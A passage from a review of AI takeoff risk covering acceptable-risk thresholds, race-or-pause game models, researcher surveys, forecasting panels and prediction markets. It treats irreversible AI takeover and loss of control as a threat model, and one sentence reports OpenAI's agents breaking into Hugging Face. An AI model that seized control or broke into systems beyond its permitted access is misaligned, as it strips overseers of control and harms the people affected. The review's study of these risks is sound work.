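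The forecasting group gives an example of where the 1% might come from. Suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks regulation might cut that risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Split across three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month.

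A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 16% over 18 months for one company, since 1 − 0.99¹⁸ is 0.165, and about 42% for three companies. These totals apply only if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. If the rules stretched it to three years and each company stayed just under the limit, the three-company total could reach 66%, so a slower takeoff would need a lower monthly limit. AI Futures Project also expects the risk to vary, and would allow more later in the takeoff than at the start.

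The group calls the limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month, spread evenly, is about one in 70,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. The group set its limit by estimating what the United States could achieve alone, not by weighing the benefits of AI against the danger, and it doesn't claim that 40% is acceptable. It would tighten the limit if other countries also regulated.

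### Two countries in a race

The limit depends on what China does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rival's choice can matter, using a model in which two states each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be catastrophic for both states. A state that pauses and still wins does not face this risk.

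The threshold in this model is the size of the loss at which a state should switch from racing to pausing. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the advantage of coming first, and is worth nothing if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C. (This C is the harm from losing control, not the cost of a pause.)

In one example, two states are evenly matched, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% but creates a 12% chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better if C is more than about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. Pausing alone is therefore better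 only if C is more than about 8.9.

The thresholds differ more when one state is ahead. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives them for evenly matched states and for a lead that would make one state 73% likely to win if both behaved alike.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| State in the lead | C above 0.4 | C above 4.3 |
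| State behind | C above 2.8 | C above 13.4 |

Between 1.6 and 8.9, two evenly matched states would both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would race if it expected the other to. An agreement that each could verify might then be enough for both to pause. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves the odds less.

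The result depends heavily on how bad a government considers catastrophe compared with defeat. One that considers domination by its rival nearly as bad as extinction will put C close to zero and race. One that considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good should pause even if an equally advanced rival does not. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys in which researchers' median estimate for extinction is often around 5% and the estimates for wider catastrophes are higher. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but anyone can vary the model's inputs. The model has only two players and one round, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a joint pause harder to sustain.

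### Risk levels that people have called tolerable

A few proposals state an acceptable risk without deriving it from a model. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, an article from the weeks around the 2024–25 US presidential transition, would let companies develop more general AI only if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. The article takes this figure, one in 50,000, from nuclear reactors. A company at the AI Futures Project's limit would run nearly 6,000 times that risk in a year. Reactor safety rests on decades of operating records and well-understood physics, and it is hard to see how any developer could show that the risk from AI was that low. In practice the rule would probably stop development of systems near the danger level, which may be its purpose.

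The public has expressed a similar view without a numerical threshold. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which Roussel and colleagues cite, found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The meaning of "demonstrably safe" is open, and a respondent might accept a risk of 1% or insist on something like the reactor standard.

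In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) suggests using forecasts to trigger regulation. Forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster or recursive self-improvement one, three, six and twelve months ahead. A probability of recursive self-improvement is much closer to the credence p than anything in the economic models, though a regulator would still need to choose the probability that triggers action.

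### Why the thresholds range from 0.002% to 97%

The table expresses each figure as the probability of catastrophe at which abstaining, pausing or slowing down becomes the better or required choice. Figures that cover a fixed period are labeled.

| Source and main assumption | Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, reactor standard | Whether to continue developing a model | 0.002% a year |
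| Binder, 0.1% background risk, danger falls 10% a year | Whether to wait another year | 1% |
| Jones, first model | Whether to use AI for another year | 1.7% a year |
| Jones, γ of 2 to 3, 10% growth only | Launch or never | 1.9% to 4.9% |
| Roussel and colleagues, even states | Race or pause | 15%, if C is 1.6 (rival pauses) or 8.9 (rival races) |
| AI Futures Project, 1% a month | Whether a company must slow down or change methods | 16% over 18 months for one company, 42% for three |
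| Bostrom's death rates, danger falls 10% a year | Whether to wait another year | 20% |
| Jones, γ of 2 to 3, mortality halved | Launch or never | 26.5% to 29% |
| Jones, near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth | Launch or never | 35% |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | Launch or never | 97% |

The highest figure, Bostrom's 97%, depends heavily on giving a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as a year of life now. At the 3% discount rate he uses in several of the timing models, 40 remaining years are worth about 18 and 1,400 years only about 33. The break-even risk then falls to 44%, or to 72% if life after superintelligence is twice as good.

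Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower Jones's thresholds. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, because extinction destroys more. With γ of 2 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because longer lives benefit every later generation and, with a constant birth rate, the population grows faster forever. The 91% figure applies only if the choice is now or never. If a safe launch is possible later, future generations can have longer lives without the early risk.

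For a temporary pause, the most important ethical premise is whose losses count during the pause. Binder's 1% threshold and the 20% threshold from Bostrom's death rates come from the same formula with the same rate of safety progress. They differ because Binder's counts the loss to humanity as a whole, which loses 0.1% of its chance of survival in a year's delay, while the other counts the loss to people now alive, one in 40 of whom would die in that year. Someone who cares about both losses will choose a threshold between 1% and 20%.

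The curvature of the utility function, γ, determines how far to go once people have become much richer, but it matters much less for a decision about the next year. Jones calibrates each version of the model to the same $250,000 value of a year of life today, so the threshold is 1.7% whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

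## Takeoff probabilities from surveys of AI researchers

Most economic models of AI risk assume that a takeoff will happen, so a government deciding whether to pause also needs an estimate of p, the probability of one. The longest record of AI researchers' views on this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked them nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports results up to the 2023 survey. The 2023 answers are now three years old, so they are better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think today.

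### How the 2023 survey worked

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a pilot, it offered payment to one of two random groups of 1,003 people, and after comparing the response rates it decided to offer everyone $50. About 18,500 of the emails arrived, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

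To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. Anyone asked about takeoff got only one of the three takeoff questions, so each has about 300 answers.

Two of the three start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines only have to be feasible, whether or not anyone uses them.

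### What the researchers answered

One group read a short argument for an intelligence explosion and rated how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% rated the argument likely or quite likely to be correct (a chance above 60%), 24% put the chance at about even, and 47% put it at 40% or less.

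The median answer is therefore "about even", but more respondents answered below that than above it, and the average is 44% if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band. With so few answers, the 29% could be off by five percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

The 44% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, because the argument is only that the loop *could* speed up progress tenfold, and a person can accept that while thinking such a speedup unlikely. The argument also does not address when, if ever, AI will do nearly all research.

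The other two groups gave percentages. AI Impacts asked 298 people to assume HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. Another 282 people estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", with a median answer of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

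A rapid takeoff could also last three or four years, but AI Impacts did not ask about any period between two years and thirty. The two answers still limit the five-year probabilities that researchers could consistently give. If the yearly chance of the speed-up starting, given that it has not already started, never rises after HLMI, a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty imply a five-year chance of between 31% and 43%. For vastly better machines, the same assumption gives 17% to 23%. The five-year figures could be lower if the yearly chance rose at first, for instance because new factories and laboratories took several years to build.

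### How well the questions match a rapid takeoff

The question about vastly better machines comes closest to the usual meaning of a rapid takeoff. But AI Impacts' wording also counts machines that are only "vastly cheaper" than people. A company might achieve that by cutting running costs without making its machines much more capable, so the answers may overestimate the probability of a rapid takeoff.

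The answers about technological progress may underestimate the probability of an intelligence explosion, because they cover all technology, including medicine and manufacturing, where physical experiments limit the pace. A respondent who doubted that drug trials would speed up tenfold could reasonably have answered 5%, even if they were sure that AI research would.

Both questions also measure time from HLMI, which requires machines that can do every task, including surgery and wiring a house. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe needs only AI that can do AI research, and it could begin, and perhaps finish, years before HLMI. Researchers who expected that had no way to say so in their answers.

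To get p, one multiplies these percentages by the chance that HLMI arrives in the relevant period. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Multiplying by 20% gives a 2% chance that HLMI arrives by 2027 and a tenfold speed-up follows within two years. For HLMI by 2047, the chance is 10%. For vastly better machines, the figures are 1% and 5%.

This calculation combines answers from different people. It also assumes that early HLMI would be no more likely to set off a takeoff than late HLMI. That is doubtful, because HLMI by 2027 would be a sign of extremely fast progress. The near-term figures are therefore probably somewhat low even as a summary of what researchers believed in 2023.

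### How the answers have changed

The table shows how the answers changed between 2016 and 2023. The takeoff rows are medians, and the years come from the combined forecasts. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument is broadly correct | about even | about even | about even |
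| Tenfold faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers moved their forecast date for HLMI 13 years earlier, but their median answers about what would happen after HLMI did not change. Perhaps they see when HLMI arrives and how fast AI advances afterward as separate questions, and that year's progress changed their view only of the first. Another possible explanation is that people who have never thought much about takeoff write down a round number such as 10%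 or 20%, and would do so in any year.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got a similar answer earlier. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed four groups, including participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, and received 170 responses. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, since it only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. This group was the most sceptical of the four, so the results of such surveys may depend on who chooses to answer.

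### Who answers

AI Impacts does not know how the 85% of researchers who did not respond to its 2023 survey would have answered. Critics suspect that people unconcerned about AI ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Some also distrust a survey from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. In the comments on *2022 ai expert survey results*, a forum post about the previous wave, a reader asked whether the prominent logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, had influenced who took part. The reply was that the team had no data on selection bias and no good way to measure it.

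The team addressed selection bias better in 2023. The $50 payment gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Questions were assigned at random, so nobody could choose a takeoff question because the topic appealed to them, and any selection happened when people decided whether to start the survey. Grace and colleagues compared participation across groups and found that most responded at similar rates. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had much the same opinions as those from the two conferences covered in 2022.

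According to AI Impacts, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part in its survey as the average person it contacted. Among those who did take part, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), such as human extinction, compared with 58% of all participants. The share was 48% among participants with 20 or more years in their field, so experience may make some difference.

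These checks would detect a survey that missed a whole category of researchers, but not one that attracted the strongest believers in AI's potential from every category. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Worried researchers may be overrepresented too. Optimists and worriers disagree about whether advanced AI will be good, but both have reason to expect it to be powerful, so an excess of either would probably raise the survey's takeoff probabilities.

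Non-response could have a large effect on the average. If the average answer on the explosion argument was 44% among the 15% who responded, and would have been 20% among everyone else, the average for the whole population would be about 24%. The 20% is only an illustration, and if non-respondents would have given the same average answer as respondents, no correction is needed.

### How the wording changes the answers

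Some participants in the survey estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

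Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The wording alone may change the answer, or participants may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. The questions also differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate may lead people to give a later date.

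The gap greatly affects p. With the date for tasks, the probability of HLMI followed within two years by a tenfold speed-up reaches 10% by 2047. With the date for occupations, it does not reach 10% until 2116. The choice of date therefore makes a large difference to how one assesses a pause that starts this decade, and the survey provides no basis for choosing between them.

Another wording effect may have lowered the takeoff probabilities. When AI Impacts asked about HLMI, half the participants named the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving, and half gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave chances. The takeoff questions used the second form, asking for the chance of a change within two years and within thirty. Participants might have predicted a faster takeoff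 if AI Impacts had asked how many years after HLMI it would have a 50% chance of happening.

Small changes in a definition can also make surveys hard to compare. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues altered the definition of HLMI, so the forum post on the 2022 results treated much of its data as not directly comparable. A member of Zhang's team commented on the post that researchers who had also answered in 2016 received the original wording. Within the 2019 survey, only this smaller group's answers can show how the same people changed their minds.

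### How researchers' other forecasts have held up

Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. No one can check their takeoff answers yet, but some of their other predictions can be checked. In 2023, the surveyed researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical question with a million-dollar reward. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the experts on a forecasting panel gave AI only a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040.

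Researchers have also expected progress too soon. Later participants gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. But the large miss in mathematics suggests that the HLMI dates given in 2023 were too late, at least for intellectual work. Earlier dates would raise p for the next few years, but would not by themselves raise the 20% or the 10%, which are conditional on HLMI having already arrived.

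### Laboratory and academic researchers

The surveys do not show how researchers reach their answers. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers. The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

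Most of the 25 prominent people interviewed expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics, and eventually to develop AI on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next, and researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The interviews produced no probabilities, and the interviewees were not a random sample, so "20 of 25" does not imply 80% of the field.

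The split could mean that people inside the companies know more, since they use systems outsiders have never seen and can watch how much faster their own work is going. They may also be biased, because someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to join a company trying to bring one about, and the company's value depends on investors believing its technology will become extremely powerful. Outsiders have a harder time telling these explanations apart as the companies share less. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at coding and research to themselves. If they are right, surveys of published authors will draw more and more on people who have not used the most advanced systems.

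However, the division between companies and universities is not clear-cut. More than half of the 22 researchers who wrote the 2026 paper on intelligence explosions with Chan have university posts, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The number of company employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* has risen from 1,171 to 1,386. One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, referred in a comment to "the coming intelligence explosion". The statement itself is more cautious and says it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress.

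Neither list of signatories can be used to estimate p. People chose to sign, nobody counted those who declined, and a researcher who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5% could honestly agree that there is "a real risk".

### Whether researchers want to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

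That would be a marked change from 2023, when AI Impacts asked 675 people what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes David Sacks's objection about less scrupulous rivals. Even so, only about 35% chose a slower rate, while 27% chose the current rate and 38% a faster one.

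Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the choices were also different. In 2023, respondents could choose "much slower" but not a halt. The question also covered AI progress in general, and a researcher might want to halt the most capable models while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging or weather forecasting.

A preference for slowing down does not show how likely a researcher thinks takeoff is. Suppose a pause would do 1% as much harm as a catastrophe. A researcher who thinks a takeoff would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a pause would halve that risk, should favour a pause if they think takeoff is more than 4% likely. They should therefore favour one even if they give takeoff only a 10% chance. A colleague who thinks a takeoff would have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a pause would cut that risk by a quarter, has a threshold of 80%,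 and should oppose a pause even if they think takeoff is 60% likely.

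## Takeoff probabilities from forecasting panels, prediction platforms and individual forecasters

Forecasting panels, unlike the surveys of AI researchers, include superforecasters, whom the organisers choose for their unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Prediction platforms let anyone take part, and in late 2026 several people who follow AI closely published probabilities of their own. The probabilities from these three sources range from 1% to more than 50%. Forecasters disagree, but much of the spread arises because they are forecasting different events. Some figures are for AI as capable as people, some for faster AI research, some for explosive economic growth, and only a few for a rapid takeoff itself.

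### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and debated them in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

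Of the results Rose Hadshar published with the institute, the one closest to a takeoff forecast is about economic growth. The institute asked whether world output in any year before 2100 would be at least 15% higher than in the best earlier year, so a recovery from a slump would not count. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so 15% growth would probably take something like an intelligence explosion. The median superforecaster gave such growth a 2.75% chance, and the median expert gave it 19%.

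Economic growth is an imperfect sign of takeoff. AI could far surpass human ability within months while factories, regulators and customers took years to catch up, and a takeoff that ended in catastrophe might never raise output. The economy could also reach 15% growth late in the century after decades of gradual progress, without a rapid takeoff.

The tournament also covered the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. The institute used Nick Bostrom's judgment to decide when AGI had arrived. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts' medians were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered.

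In a follow-up survey over the next few months, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% to growth above 15% by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The institute had called the 2070 event "transformative AI" and defined it by the growth rate, while the 2100 question mentioned only growth. Perhaps the label made people think of AI, and the growth rate alone made them think of economic history. Either way, the forecasts were imprecise enough that a gap of a few percentage points between two such medians means little.

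Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Samotsvety defined AGI differently, as AI that could pass for a highly capable person in a probing conversation, and ChatGPT had been released between the two forecasts, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. One tournament team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters did go on to underestimate recent progress more than AI experts did.

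### A forecast of faster AI research

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on an event much closer to an intelligence explosion, a tripling of the pace of AI progress by 2029. The median expert put the chance at about 20% and the median superforecaster at about 8%.

A tripling would compress three years of progress into one. That just about meets Chan and colleagues' definition, years of advances in months, but it is a mild case. Three years of progress might not take AI from human level to far beyond it, so a rapid takeoff should be less likely than a tripling by the same date.

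### The disputed 23%

The institute's main project since June 2025 has been the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

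However, the institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. Each answer was therefore a forecast of a vote, not the probability of a scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) illustrates the difference with an election. A candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote has a higher chance than that of winning, perhaps 70% or 90%.

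Experts with very different beliefs can forecast the same vote share. Suppose one expert sees a 5% chance that 80% of the panel will choose rapid progress and a 95% chance that 20% will. That expert's forecast is the average, 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Another expert sees a 40% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 60% chance that only 5% will, which also averages 23%. But the first expert sees a 5% chance that at least half the panel will choose rapid progress, while the second sees a 40% chance. The forecast share necessarily equals this probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous, whichever scenario it chooses.

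Some experts may not have averaged. If the first expert had named only the likeliest outcome, the answer would have been 20%, which would not have reflected the 5% chance of a landslide.

One of the report's authors defended the method in the comments, saying that asking people to predict the panel's verdict let the institute reward good forecasts. The author maintained that the results could be treated as the probability that reality "best matches" a scenario, but agreed that the report should have included that qualification. By 2 December the institute had gone further and reworded the result to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

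The critic also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. The critic argued that without an option for stagnation, the list could pull people's answers upwards. The author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought that scenario had already come true. The author also said that the institute had designed the question for the middle of the range, and personally would not use it to judge extreme possibilities, which include a rapid takeoff.

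The corrected 23% would still be a poor estimate of p because the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, so steady progress over five years would count the same as a sudden jump in the last few months.

Wording can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. The critic cited a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The report's author thought this problem was specific to very low probabilities. If so, it casts more doubt on a takeoff forecast of 1% than on one of 30%.

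### The panel in 2026

The institute avoided the voting problem in the panel's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This either happens or does not, so the answer is an ordinary probability.

AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance, with a median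 date of 2047 if it happens. A takeoff from AGI to far more capable systems would come later, if at all.

Experts and superforecasters also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach the top level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. This is probably the closest the panel came to forecasting a completed takeoff, though AI could be far more capable than people by 2040 without yet having changed the world that much. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.2 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

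These forecasts are more than six months old. They came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR published its estimate in November of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which changed many other forecasters' minds. The panel's ninth wave, in May and June, assumed rapid progress by 2030 and asked about the harm that might follow. It therefore provides evidence about q, the danger given takeoff, but not about p.

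### Prediction platforms

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus or Manifold. Metaculus users enter probabilities or ranges of dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Manifold users trade shares in an outcome with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

Hadshar reports that at the end of October 2022, the Metaculus community's median date was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. These medians are compatible with a large chance of a fast takeoff, despite the twelve-year gap. If weak AGI were certain to arrive in 2028, strong AGI could have a 45% chance of arriving in 2029 and still have a median date of 2040. One tournament team noted that the median for weak AGI had moved six years closer during 2022.

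Metaculus has also asked users directly how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. The share of the forecast below 24 months is a probability of a rapid takeoff, given that weak AGI has arrived. Multiplying it by the chance that weak AGI arrives in time gives p, as with the researchers' answers about HLMI.

Such forecasts are hard to interpret because they start from weak AGI. A system qualifies as weak AGI by passing a handful of tests, including holding a convincing conversation and learning a video game, and it could pass them all without being any use as an AI researcher. A takeoff measured from that point will look long even if its last stage takes only a few months. The question also resolves only when superintelligence arrives, so forecasters who correctly expect a gap of forty years will get credit much later than those who correctly expect a gap of one year.

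On Manifold, the person who creates a question usually decides how it resolves. This works well for election results, but when the question is whether superintelligence exists, traders are betting partly on the creator's opinion, much as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's members were forecasting one another's opinions.

#### Why markets pay badly for forecasts of catastrophe

A bet on rapid AI takeoff can be a poor investment even for someone who correctly predicts it. Suppose a real-money contract pays $1 if a rapid takeoff happens before 2029, and a trader puts the probability at 30%. The trader also thinks one takeoff in five would end in catastrophe, which leaves a 24% chance of being able to spend the winnings. If a good takeoff made everyone so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to the trader, the contract would be worth 12 cents to them.

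The opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no takeoff, is worth 70 cents to the same trader. The trader would therefore bet on a takeoff when the takeoff contract cost less than 12 cents, and against one when it cost more than 30 cents. Between those prices the trader has no reason to trade, so the 30% belief has no effect on the market. The problem is worse for a contract on human extinction. The winners could never collect, so nobody has a financial reason to buy it at any price, and everyone who sells it keeps the money.

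The delay before payout lowers the price further. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in five years is worth 78 cents today, so a 30% chance of receiving it is worth about 23 cents, even with no risk of catastrophe.

Play money and points probably reduce these distortions, since people forecasting for fun or reputation may simply enter what they believe. But a correct forecast of catastrophe still earns them nothing. Paying people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will conclude avoids this problem because the payment does not have to wait for the event, though people can then earn it by sharing the group's mistakes.

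### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project, which proposed the monthly limit on risk, has the most detailed public model of how a takeoff might unfold. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the full automation of coding and the arrival of AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025, the model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

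In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of the software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously assumed. Nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, so in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added another method, which extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and the forecast dates barely changed.

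The forecasts changed a great deal in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, as an estimate of p should.

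#### What the update rests on

The biggest influence on the group was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May 2026 in one version of their calculation, so if METR's low figure is right, AI's contribution may hardly have grown since the spring.

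Lifland and colleagues then forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste (skill at deciding which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks done by AI give late 2027, and staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. None of these extrapolations allows for progress accelerating further as AI takes over more of the work. But several rely on data from the same one or two companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

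The group's full model gives an earlier date, February 2027, once they discard every simulated future in which AI's contribution has not reached 1.7 by November 2026. This step is somewhat suspect because, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures reached 1.7 by then. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened was probably wrong about something, and the few remaining futures may match only because of extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion. They also wrote quickly and expect there may be modelling mistakes, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main result.

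The 35–65% figure is therefore a judgment informed by models. It is closer to a takeoff forecast than anything from the panels, because a move from AI's present level to beating top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027 would be rapid under any definition that allows a takeoff to last months or a few years.

### Individual forecasts in November 2026

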